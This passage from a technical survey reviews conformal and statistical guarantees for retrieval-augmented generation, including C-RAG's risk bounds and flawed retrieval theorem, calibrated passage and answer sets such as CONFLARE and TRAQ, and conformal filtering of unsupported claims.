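C-RAG's other guarantee covers a set of configurations. The user chooses a target level, and C-RAG certifies every configuration that passes a Bonferroni-corrected test. The proof wrongly assumes that the tests are independent, when they all use the same calibration examples, but the result still holds because Bonferroni does not need independence. Kang and colleagues also describe a less wasteful version that reallocates a configuration's share of delta, once it passes, to those that have not yet passed.

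They also considered conformal risk control, which would give a tighter guarantee on the average, but decided against it because many generation procedures have several settings and a non-monotone loss.

### Allowing for a change in the queries

All of this assumes that future queries resemble the calibration queries. C-RAG relaxes the assumption by letting the user name a maximum distance ρ between the two distributions. It uses the Hellinger distance, which for distributions p and q over the same items is

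H = √( 1 − Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ) ).

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose half of a helpdesk's queries concern billing and half concern repairs. A shift to 64% billing and 36% repairs gives a distance of 0.1, provided the mix of queries within each topic stays the same. The distance is also 0.1 if 2% of the queries are of an entirely new kind.

The bound looks for the worst distribution within distance ρ. Before any allowance for sampling error, it replaces the average loss R̂ with

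R̂ + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R̂) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) σ̂,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the calibration losses. Take a distance of 0.1, an average loss of 0.20 and a variance of 0.05, so that σ̂ is 0.224. The middle term is 0.016. This is how much the average would rise if 2% of the queries were new and the pipeline failed on all of them. The last term is 0.062, and it covers shifts toward queries that the pipeline already handles badly. The total is about 0.28.

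The allowance for sampling error is much larger when the calibration set is small. With 500 examples and delta = 0.1, C-RAG's full formula gives a bound of about 0.50, compared with 0.23 when the queries do not change. With 10,000 examples it gives about 0.33. Part of the increase is avoidable, because an intermediate step of the proof already bounds the average loss on the shifted queries, at about 0.37 for 500 examples. The remaining steps add a second allowance for sampling error, which a bound on the average does not need.

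Choosing ρ is a harder problem, because the certificate requires an upper limit on the distance and the user has to assume one. A team can compare the topics in last month's queries with those in its calibration set, but this gives only a lower limit, because the queries within each topic may also have changed. The bound also assumes a fixed pipeline, so it does not cover changes to the stored documents, even if the queries stay the same.

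Kang and colleagues tested the shift bound by drawing test sets at random and giving the examples random weights. The weighted average losses stayed below the bound, which rose roughly linearly with distance and remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2. This test is mild because random weights favour hard queries no more than easy ones, so they seldom move the average loss far, whereas a real change may bring in the queries that the pipeline handles worst. A later section covers observed failures of this kind.

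### The 2024 experiments

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small open model that is now several generations old, with delta = 0.1. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. The tasks in the four datasets were to write an email subject line (AESLC), a sentence that uses given concepts (CommonGen), a description of a structured data record (DART) and a restaurant description (E2E). The retrievers searched more than six million documents from 30 public datasets.

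Of the four retrievers, the lowest bounds usually came from a model trained on data from the same domain as the tests and from OpenAI's general-purpose ada embedding model, which was the better of the two on CommonGen. The keyword method BM25 and the open embedding model BGE generally had higher bounds, but all four retrievers gave lower bounds than using no retrieval. Adding retrieved examples lowered the bound more than generating extra answers did.

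Kang and colleagues give exact figures for AESLC, where they compared three language models using the ada retriever. Each figure is an upper bound on the average loss.

| Model | No retrieved examples | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.897 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.772 |

These risks are high. Even the best entry guarantees an average ROUGE-L of only 0.228. A good subject line can share few words with the reference, so this figure does not mean that 77% of the subject lines were bad, but it gives a prospective user little idea of how useful the output would be. A later section discusses text overlap as a measure of quality.

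The bound generally fell as the number of examples grew, but for Llama-2-7B, one example gave a slightly worse bound than none. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because the experiments had no condition with randomly chosen examples. Any few examples of emails with subject lines might have taught the model much of what it needed.

To check the bounds, Kang and colleagues drew many random test sets and found that the average losses stayed below the certified values, in some cases by only about 0.001. They take this as evidence that the bounds are tight. But they measured that gap from the highest of many noisy averages, so the gap to the true risk is probably larger. The check also redraws only the test set, although delta is the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. A direct check would recalibrate many times and count how often the bound fell below the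 risk measured on a large test set. Kang and colleagues do not report how many calibration examples they used, so readers cannot recompute the bounds.

### The theorem that retrieval helps

The theorem is the most ambitious part of C-RAG. It gives conditions under which the certified bound with retrieval is lower than the bound without it, with probability at least

1 − p_t − p_r.

The term p_t depends on the language model and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The term p_r depends on the retriever and is about 25/(16N) for a very large collection, where N is the number of retrieved examples. With five examples, p_r is 0.31, so the theorem would guarantee at best a 69% probability of improvement. With one example, the formula gives a value above 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

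The model is much simpler than a real language model. It has a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each piece of the input receives. Each retrieved example is one token, and so is the output. A retrieved example is "positive" if it has the same correct answer as the query.

The argument has three steps. First, a retriever that usually scores positive examples above negative ones will find mostly positive examples in a large collection. Second, the attention layer gives each positive example a weight of at least d, which pushes the output toward the right answer. Third, a better output means fewer errors, which reduces the average loss on the calibration set and therefore the bound.

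The second step fails because the theorem's conditions contradict each other. The theorem requires N to be greater than 2/d, and its retrieval conditions imply that more than half of the N retrieved examples are positive on average. If d is 0.1, the theorem needs more than 20 examples, of which more than 10 are positive on average. Eleven positive examples with an attention weight of at least 0.1 each would have a total weight of at least 1.1, but attention weights always add up to 1. The same contradiction arises for every value of d, so no model satisfies the theorem's conditions. The companion theorem for shifted queries has the same requirement and the same problem.

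The third step has a separate gap. The proof shows that retrieval raises the average margin, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. It then concludes that more answers are right, which does not follow. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly by a margin of 0.1 and gets the other four wrong by 0.1. With retrieval, it answers five correctly by 0.9 and gets five wrong by 0.1. The average margin rises from 0.02 to 0.40, but the model makes one more error.

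Different conditions might repair the proof, but one of its assumptions would still fit practice badly. Kang and colleagues require the model to be "better than random" without retrieval, which they define as a positive average margin. A model that is always fully confident and answers 40% of open-ended questions correctly has an average margin of −0.2, so it fails this condition even though it is far better than chance. Organisations often use RAG for exactly the questions their model cannot answer alone.

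### Whether retrieval helps real models

Experiments suggest that retrieval often helps most when the model has the least relevant knowledge. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on questions about Aventuria, a fictional world they had no knowledge of. Both scored close to the minimum without retrieval, and every retrieval setup raised their scores by a wide margin. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised the open model Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to 48.5 on 250 questions about fusion research, while the stronger GPT-5.4 gained much less.

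Retrieval can also make answers worse. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters on trivia and multi-step questions. The largest of the four in the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. When given passages from an ordinary retriever, it correctly answered 8.0% of the questions it had missed but got wrong 51.2% of those it had answered correctly. Overall, its accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

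The retriever in that test was weak because the collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so Pandey also tried putting a passage containing the answer first in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B then gained about four points overall but still lost 41.6% of the answers it had known. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the harm somewhat because it marked some wordy correct answers as wrong. The models are also small and dated, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to current systems. The test does show that a good retriever is not enough to guarantee an improvement.

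Retrieving more text can also hurt performance, although the probability in C-RAG's theorem rises with the number of examples. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters solved fewer problems as the input grew longer, even when they could reproduce the relevant text almost perfectly.

Later theoretical work is more cautious about retrieval. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified regression problem in which retrieved texts act as noisy examples. Their results suggest that retrieval has a limit that ordinary worked examples do not. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* models both the benefit and the harm of retrieved text and tries to balance them.

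### What later studies certify

Much of the later work uses the same kind of statistical methods but replaces text overlap with a loss closer to what users care about. *CARE* (2026) controls two errors in medical summaries, invented statements and omitted ones. It limits invented statements with a single threshold set by conformal risk control. Controlling omissions involves two settings, so *CARE* chooses them with the fixed-sequence version of Learn then Test.

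*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies C-RAG's two guarantees to the generation of unsafe text, without retrieval. Its loss is one minus the probability that a guardrail model, a classifier that screens outputs, assigns to "safe". The certificate therefore bounds the average loss as scored by the guardrail, and harmful text that the guardrail misses counts as safe. The paper also repeats the notation that seems to imply a guarantee for each output.

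Other studies, among them *BalanceRAG*, certify selective risk, the error rate among the answers a pipeline gives. This addresses a limit of C-RAG, which can measure a pipeline's average loss and compare configurations but cannot withhold a doubtful answer. If every configuration is wrong on 30% of queries, no amount of calibration data will certify an error rate of 10%. *COIN* (2025) uses the exact binomial bound to set a confidence threshold for answering. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) pursues the same kind of guarantee when several parties hold the data and must keep it private.

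Allowing a system to abstain does not always make it possible to certify. The average error on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, was 80%, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* could not certify any configuration there, even at a 20% target.

### Using a calibration result

A whole-pipeline certificate is practical because it requires only outputs and labels. A team can certify a system built on a commercial model without access to the model's internals or an understanding of how retrieval and generation errors interact. The certificate applies only to the version of the pipeline the team calibrated, so they have to calibrate again if the provider updates the model or an engineer changes the prompt. It also doesn't show which stage to repair.

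Two certificates also do not show whether retrieval helps. A smaller upper bound with retrieval than without it suggests that it does, but each bound only limits its own pipeline's risk from above. A team can test this by running both versions on the same queries and counting how many answers retrieval corrects and how many it spoils. Suppose that on 500 queries it corrects 40 wrong answers and spoils 20 right ones. If retrieval were equally likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time, so the team has good evidence that retrieval lowers its error rate. The team can also look for what the 20 spoiled queries have in common.

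## Calibrated sets that include the needed evidence or the correct answer

A team that wants to know which stage to repair can give each stage its own guarantee. The split conformal rule suits this because its sets can be built to include a passage, an answer or a piece of evidence about a claim.

### Retrieving enough passages

Most pipelines give the generator a fixed number of passages. Five may be too many for an easy question and too few for one whose answer is in the eighth-ranked passage. *CONFLARE* (Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed number with a similarity cutoff. Developers first gather calibration questions whose answers are in the document collection. For each question, they go down the ranked list of passages until they reach one that contains the answer, and record its similarity to the question. They then set the cutoff so that a share 1 − alpha of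 these similarities are above it. For a new question, the system retrieves every passage above the cutoff.

With 300 calibration questions and alpha at 5%, the split conformal rule sets the cutoff at the 286th-highest similarity. For a new question, the most similar chunk containing the answer reaches this cutoff with probability 286/301, just over 95%. CONFLARE uses an ordinary percentile without the n + 1 correction, which gives about 94.7%. The difference is small with 300 questions, but with 20 the ordinary percentile would give about 90.5%.

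The method guarantees that at least one chunk containing the answer reaches the prompt, on average over answerable questions like those in the calibration set. Rouzrokh and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how many chunks a 95% cutoff would return. They warn that a strict target or a poor embedding model could result in more text than the generator can take in.

They also suggest that a language model could write the calibration questions from the documents. This takes little work, but such questions probably reuse the documents' wording and so have higher similarity to them than a real patient's question would. The cutoff would then be too high, and real coverage would fall short of the target.

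### Filtering what the generator reads

Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, apply the same idea after retrieval to remove irrelevant text. They cut the retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and score each one either by its embedding similarity to the query or by a relevance rating from GPT-4o. They use Llama 3.3-70B to label the calibration snippets as relevant or not, and checked a tenth of its labels by hand. They set the threshold so that a share 1 − alpha of the relevant calibration snippets pass.

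Coverage here is the probability that the filter keeps a given relevant snippet, which is a poor guide to whether any one query keeps its evidence. Suppose one query has 90 relevant snippets and ten others have one each. A filter that drops ten of these 100 snippets has 90% coverage, but it could leave ten of the eleven queries with no evidence.

The table gives the results on NeuCLIR, a collection for which human annotators listed the facts a good answer should contain. F1 measures how well the generated answers match those facts.

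| Target level (alpha) | Text removed, embedding score | F1 | Text removed, GPT-4o score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

Measured coverage met the target throughout. The improvements at 0.05 and 0.10 are statistically significant but small. The GPT-4o filter removed almost the same amount of text at 0.10 and 0.20, because GPT-4o's ratings take few distinct values, yet the F1 scores differ by 0.02. The table is therefore better evidence that the text can be removed without making the answers worse than that removing it improves them.

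Chakraborty and colleagues report that a fixed similarity cutoff of 0.50 and the conformal embedding filter at alpha = 0.10 each removed 35% of the text, but the fixed cutoff kept 76% of the relevant snippets and the conformal filter kept at least 90%. This difference is hard to interpret because the conformal filter is also a fixed similarity cutoff, chosen using labels. If both used the same embedding model, they should have kept nearly the same snippets. One possible explanation is that the 76% is an average over queries, whereas the conformal figure pools all relevant snippets. In that case, the typical query lost much more than 10% of its evidence.

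### What a "trusted" passage guarantees

Neither method limits how much irrelevant text gets through. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy this is to overlook. The researchers retrieve the top ten chunks for each question and mark some as trusted, setting the threshold so that 90% of the correct calibration chunks pass. On most of their datasets, a chunk is correct if it comes from the right document.

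This procedure supports the guarantee

P(chunk is trusted, given that it is correct) ≥ 0.9.

Calibration guarantees that a correct chunk is trusted with probability at least 0.9, but the paper states the reverse, that a trusted chunk is correct with probability at least 0.9. Suppose the retriever returns 1,000 chunks, of which 100 are correct, and the threshold lets through 90 correct chunks and 300 incorrect ones. The filter has kept 90% of the correct chunks, but only 23% of the trusted chunks are correct. Calibration cannot prevent this because the threshold depends only on the scores of correct chunks.

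With Llama-3-8B as the generator, filtering raised the rate of answers judged consistent from 53.0% to 59.5% on ExpertQA but lowered it from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA, a set of financial questions. Only 61.4% of the TAT-QA questions had any trusted chunk. Geissler and colleagues explain that the retriever often failed to get the correct chunk into the top ten.

They describe this failure as a break in exchangeability. It is probably more exact to say that the guarantee still holds for correct chunks that reach the top ten, as long as calibration and test questions go through the same retriever, but does not cover questions whose correct chunk is missing. They recommend checking the share of questions with at least one trusted chunk. A share far below 90% is a useful warning, but a high share does not establish coverage, since the trusted chunks may be wrong.

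### From passages to answers

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extends the conformal guarantee from the passages to the answer. It builds one conformal set of passages and another of answers, then combines them.

The passage set works much like CONFLARE's, except that the calibration data are questions whose most relevant passage is already marked. The answer set needs a measure of the model's confidence in each answer, which is harder to obtain. Probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5, one of the two models tested. Even when they are available, the probability of an answer is divided among all the ways of wording it.

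Li and colleagues therefore sample 30 answers for each pair of question and passage and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if their word-overlap score exceeds 0.7 or, in another version, if an entailment model predicts that each implies the other. A group's confidence is its share of the samples, so a group of 18 answers has a confidence of 0.6. Calibration then sets a confidence threshold that the correct group passes often enough when the model has the right passage. Bad grouping, like any poor conformal score, only makes the sets larger.

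For a new question, TRAQ builds an answer set for every passage in the passage set, merges these sets and regroups the answers to remove duplicates. One test question was who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. Ordinary RAG gave Gary Busey, Barbra Streisand and Garland herself. TRAQ's set contained the correct answer, James Mason, along with Garland, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye.

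### Splitting the error budget

The combined guarantee rests on a union bound, the same argument that underlies the Bonferroni correction. Suppose the target is 90% coverage and the team allows each stage to fail on 5% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, on average at most 50 will have a passage set without the relevant passage. For at most 50, the answer set built from the relevant passage will lack the correct answer. The final set can miss the correct answer only if at least one of these things happens, so

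P(final set misses) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

If the two kinds of failure were independent, at least one would occur on 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of questions, so the union bound is only slightly too high. If both stages failed on the same 50 questions, the rate would be 5%. The final set's error rate can be lower than either figure because the generator sometimes finds the correct answer in a different passage, or without help from the passage. This is why TRAQ's measured coverage was usually above the target.

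The team can divide the error budget unequally between passages and answers. Allowing 2% for passages and 8% for answers gives the same 90% guarantee as an equal split, but the sets differ in size. A strict passage target adds passages, each of which brings its own answers, while a strict answer target adds unlikely answers for every passage. Li and colleagues search for a good split with Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few splits, fits a statistical model of how set size depends on the split, and uses the model to choose the next split. They run this search on 300 questions and then compute the final thresholds on another 300, so the search does not invalidate the guarantee. At targets of 80% and 90%, the sets were 16.2% smaller on average than without the search.

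They also offer a version with a failure probability, delta, for users who will calibrate only once. It splits delta equally between the stages, as it does alpha. This version produces larger sets. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions with a 90% target, they averaged 16.7 distinct answers, compared with 10.3 in the basic version.

In *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2024) study search engines that first retrieve documents and then rank them. They set a separate target for each stage but measure the ranking loss on the output of the retrieval stage, so this loss already includes the effect of retrieval errors. The two targets therefore don't have to be added together, as they would under a union bound.

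The main procedure builds on Learn then Test. It divides the allowed failure probability delta equally among the m possible retrieval thresholds and tests each at level delta/m. When a retrieval threshold passes, the procedure runs a fixed-sequence test, also at level delta/m, on the ranking thresholds paired with it, starting with the most cautious. With probability at least 1 − delta, every pair of thresholds that passes both tests meets both targets. The experiments used web-search data without a language model, but the same reasoning would apply to a generator.

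The error budget shrinks quickly when a system searches several times. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that decides when to search, up to four times per question. For each search, the system converts the retrieval scores into probabilities and keeps passages in rank order until their combined probability reaches a calibrated threshold. It therefore keeps fewer passages when one scores well above the rest than when the scores are similar.

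The target for each search is 80% coverage. If a question needs evidence from two searches, the union bound guarantees only 60% coverage for both, and for three only 40%. The threshold comes from just 239 queries, so the actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Another model prepared those queries by splitting up benchmark questions, but the system writes its own queries and training changes how it writes them, so exchangeability is doubtful even for a single search.

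With an 8-billion-parameter model, CAS answered 46.4% of questions correctly on average across seven datasets, compared with 40.0% for Search-R1, the method it builds on. CAS also changes how the model learns, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the retrieval sets.

### Evidence for and against a claim

A set of supporting passages can give a one-sided view when sources disagree. To address this, Jenkins and Cardei calibrate support and refutation separately in their evidence sets, introduced earlier with the coronavirus case-count example. An entailment model estimates the probability that each passage supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. For each calibration claim, the method finds the truly supporting passage with the highest support probability. It then sets a threshold so that a share 1 − alpha of these passages pass. It sets a second threshold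 in the same way for refuting passages.

Jenkins and Cardei tested the method on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with different revisions of a Wikipedia paragraph, so a claim often has evidence both for and against it. They added six unrelated passages for each claim, calibrated on 2,000 claims and tested on another 2,000.

| Target coverage for each side | Support coverage | Refutation coverage | Passages in the average support set | Average share that truly support the claim |
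|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 4.87 | 33.2% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 3.26 | 44.5% |
| 80% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 2.03 | 56.6% |

Across five targets from 70% to 95%, the largest deviations in coverage were 3.0 points for support and 5.4 for refutation, both above the target. The 5.4-point deviation is larger than chance would normally produce. Jenkins and Cardei suggest it occurs because many of the entailment model's probabilities bunch together near the extremes. Another possible reason is a slight difference between the dataset's training split, which supplied the calibration claims, and its validation split, which supplied the test claims. With a weaker entailment model, support coverage at the 90% target was 87.7%, and the shortfall persisted when they redrew the samples. A difference between the splits could explain this too, since the entailment model's quality should not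 affect coverage.

If each side has 95% coverage, the union bound guarantees at least 90% joint coverage. On the 1,196 test claims with evidence on both sides, joint coverage was 92.1%. Two independent sides at exactly 95% would give 90.25%, so most of the 2.1-point margin over the bound comes from each side exceeding its own target, and a more refined way of combining the sides would gain little here.

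These figures all count a claim as covered if the set contains at least one of its supporting passages. That is enough for a reviewer who needs a starting point, but an auditor may need every relevant passage. To cover that case, the method calibrates on the weakest truly supporting passage instead of the strongest. At the 90% target, this raised the share of claims with all their supporting passages in the set from 45.7% to 91.6%, and the average support set grew from 3.26 passages to 8.31.

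The calibrated threshold can be lower than a developer would be likely to choose by intuition. At the 90% target, the support set included any passage that the entailment model gave at least an 8.2% probability of supporting the claim. With a cutoff of 70%, support coverage was only 75.2%. Jenkins and Cardei also tried many fixed cutoffs on the test data, and the one with about 91% coverage returned 3.07 passages on average, so calibration did not produce smaller sets. Its advantage is that it found a suitable cutoff without using the test data.

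### Missing evidence and oversized sets

A threshold cannot recover a passage that is missing from the pool it filters. CONFLARE searches the whole collection, so the answer only has to be somewhere in the collection. The other methods start from a short list of passages, so their guarantees cover only questions whose evidence is on that list.

Li and colleagues tested TRAQ only on questions for which the retriever ranked the relevant passage in its top 20 and the model produced a correct answer among its 30 samples. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, the relevant passage reached the top 20 for only 75.7% of the test questions. A 90% guarantee limited to those questions therefore ensures coverage of at most 68% of all test questions, and less once we also exclude those that the model cannot answer.

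A small live test of the evidence sets had a more extreme result. Jenkins and Cardei turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, retrieved eight passages for each and had a small model write answers, which they broke down into 194 atomic claims. The retriever had found no supporting passage for 176 of these. The support set contained a supporting passage for 17 of the other 18, which is 94% of those claims but 9% of all 194. Most of the claims were remarks by the model about what its passages lacked, so a better generator would have improved the figure. The method also did not reliably detect missing evidence, since it never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence on either side.

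One remedy is to keep the difficult questions and count them as misses. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for sampled answers, without retrieval, in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*. They draw 20 answers per question and apply conformal risk control to all calibration questions, including those with no correct sample. If 75 of 500 calibration questions have no correct sample, even a set of all 20 answers misses on those 75, so the lowest target miss rate the rule can certify is 76/501, about 15.2%. Measured coverage usually fell short when the target miss rate was below this floor, and met or stayed close to the target when it was above. Drawing more samples lowers the floor, but each extra sample helps less than the one before.

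The same accounting would work for a RAG pipeline, with a failed retrieval counted as a miss. The TRAQ paper instead proposes adding "I do not know" to the set when a classifier predicts that the model cannot answer. This extends the guarantee to every question, but a set that contains "I do not know" and several wrong answers then counts as a success.

A set can also meet its coverage target but be too large to help the reader. With a 90% target, TRAQ's average set for GPT-3.5 had between 5.9 and 12.6 distinct answers, depending on the dataset. For Llama-2 on trivia questions, it had 117.9. Producing the sets also takes more computation, since 30 samples for each of about 15 passages means about 450 generated answers per question. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, lowering the target from 90% to 80% reduced the average set from 10.3 answers to 6.1, and lowering it to 50% reduced the average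 to 3.0.

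## Calibrated removal of unsupported claims and citations

A reader can scan a set of six short answers but would struggle to use six medical histories. For long answers, the system can instead return a single text after deleting the parts most likely to be wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the split conformal rule to decide how much to delete.

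They treat a vague answer as a large conformal set. "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true whether he was born in Hodgenville or Louisville, so it is compatible with more possible facts than a statement that names the town. Deleting detail enlarges this set, just as lowering a confidence cutoff enlarges a set of candidate answers. The system never has to list the set, because the reader sees only the shortened answer.

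### The lowest safe threshold

Calibration starts with questions that have known answers. For each question, the pipeline writes an answer, a language model splits it into atomic claims, and a scoring function scores each claim, with higher scores meant for claims more likely to be right. Annotators label each claim as supported or unsupported. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims against Google, so their guarantee concerns truth, whereas checking claims only against the retrieved documents would give a guarantee about faithfulness.

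Suppose a shop's assistant answers a question about a washing machine's warranty with five claims.

| Claim | Score | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts two years | 0.93 | Yes |
| It covers the motor | 0.85 | Yes |
| It covers accidental damage | 0.66 | No |
| The customer must keep the receipt | 0.52 | Yes |
| Repairs take three days | 0.31 | No |

The lowest safe threshold for this answer is 0.66, the highest score of any unsupported claim. If the filter keeps only claims that score above 0.66, two remain, both supported. Any lower threshold would let through the unsupported claim about accidental damage. The filter also removes the correct claim about the receipt, because it scored lower than the claim about accidental damage.

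The team finds the lowest safe threshold for each calibration answer and applies the split conformal rule to these values. With 99 answers and a 90% target, the filter's threshold is the 90th smallest value. Suppose this is 0.70. The filter then removes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.70 or less, and a language model rewrites the remaining claims as a paragraph. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, its own lowest safe threshold is at most 0.70 with probability at least 90%, and in that case all the claims the filter keeps are supported.

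The guarantee therefore covers all the retained claims in an answer together. This is usually much stricter than a 90% guarantee for each claim. If an answer had five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, only 59% of such answers would be free of errors. To reach 90%, each claim would have to be right about 98% of the time.

### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without retrieval, using 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelling the claims by hand. One of their two practical scorers generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim. With this frequency score, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, and the filter removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of error-free answers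 rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the gain was similar, and the filter removed only about a tenth of the claims.

The measured rates were close to their targets on average, as they would be with any scorer. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that when the calibration values are all different, the rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). A bad scorer affects only the number of correct claims that the filter deletes. Individual results varied, with a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because each test used only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for measurement.

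### Thresholds that depend on the query

A single threshold can work well on average and fail for some groups of queries. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this with 8,516 short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. After ordinary conformal filtering, biographies of people who probably appear less in the training data were substantially less likely to meet a lenient standard of at most three false claims each. A stricter standard would have left little text because the scores were too weak.

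The simplest remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. This works if the groups do not overlap and each has enough data. At a 95% target, a group with fewer than 19 calibration answers would get an infinite threshold, so the filter would delete everything.

Cherian and colleagues instead use quantile regression to fit the threshold as a function of the query's features. At a 90% target, the regression penalizes a fitted threshold by 0.9 for each unit it falls below an answer's lowest safe threshold and by 0.1 for each unit above it. The total penalty is smallest when the fitted threshold is safe for about 90% of the answers. If the features record which groups a query belongs to, the fitted threshold is also safe for about 90% of the answers in each group, even when groups overlap. The new answer's lowest safe threshold is unknown, so the method refits the regression with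 the new answer included at different trial values. It then uses the largest trial value that does not exceed the threshold fitted with it.

A small random adjustment to the threshold makes the guarantee hold exactly in every group chosen in advance. In the biography test, the method met its target for both famous and obscure people by keeping more claims about people whose pages had many visitors and fewer about the rest.

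They also let the target vary between answers. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% target removed nearly all of the answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. Their method uses the query and the answer to predict how far the target must fall for the filter to keep at least 70% of the claims. It then calibrates the filter for these varying targets and reports the target with each answer. Among answers reported at 70–80%, between 70% and 80% should contain no false claim. On medical questions, the reported targets ranged from 50% to 85%.

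The longer shingles answer therefore gives more information, but there is up to a 37% chance that some of it is wrong. This might suit a doctor who will check the answer. A hospital that has promised that at most 10% of its answers will contain errors cannot use it, because lowering the target for difficult queries breaks that promise.

Better scores reduce the need for this compromise. Cherian and colleagues combined four signals: the frequency score, the model's own rating of the claim, the probability it gives to a one-word verdict on the claim, and the claim's position in the answer. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to maximise the number of claims that survive filtering. Changing the weights also changes the calibrated threshold, so they derived a formula for how the threshold responds. On the medical questions, with a 90% target, the filter still kept only 39% of the claims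 on average, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone. Some of this gain may come from using four signals rather than from learning their weights.

### Scoring claims against the retrieved passages

None of these scores uses retrieved documents. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, introduce a method called Conformal-RAG, which does. For a query x, a claim c and the retrieved passages d, the score is

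R(c) = max over d of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d),

where sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings and negative scores become 0. A claim scores well if it resembles a passage that also resembles the query. If a passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the query and 0.7 to the claim, it gives the claim a score of 0.56.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the score with the question of how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The claim that Britain's National Health Service considers a small amount of alcohol usually safe scored 0.472. The claim that there is no exact waiting time scored 0.231 and was deleted because it fell below 0.257, the threshold for a 75% target. Feng and colleagues describe the deleted claim as true but irrelevant, although it seems to be the most direct answer to the question.

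The score also measures how closely a claim resembles a passage, rather than whether the passage supports it. A claim that the second vaccine dose is due after two to six weeks closely resembles a passage that gives two to six months, and would probably get a high score. High-scoring false claims like this raise the threshold, so the filter deletes more correct claims.

The experiments used GPT-4o to write the answers, split them into claims, label the claims and merge those that remained after filtering. Three of the datasets, FActScore, PopQA and HotpotQA, draw on Wikipedia, and the fourth, MedLFQA, contains medical questions from five sources. The baseline was Mohri and Hashimoto's method with confidence scores taken directly from a language model. Both methods kept average factuality at or above the target, but Conformal-RAG removed fewer claims on all four datasets. The largest reported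 difference was on FActScore with an 85% target, where Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims and the baseline removed 86.8%.

This gap probably overstates the value of the new score. Feng and colleagues describe the baseline as relying only on what the model learned in training. If its answers were also written without documents, they would have contained more errors, and any scorer would have had to remove more claims. Feng and colleagues note that at lower targets Conformal-RAG could keep essentially every claim, because the answers already contained few errors. A fairer test would apply both scores to the same answers.

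Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test by giving the generator the reference text in every case and varying only whether the scorer, also a language model, could read it. On mathematics problems, the scorer kept a larger share of the true claims at every target when it could read the reference text. Retrieved text therefore seems to help with scoring as well as writing, though how much it helps in Conformal-RAG is unclear.

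Feng and colleagues also calibrated separate thresholds for each of the five medical sources, which they treated as groups. Both Conformal-RAG and the baseline came close to the target in every group, though the baseline varied somewhat more. The source of each question was known. In practice, a developer would often need a classifier to assign questions to groups, and the guarantee would then apply to the groups as the classifier defines them.

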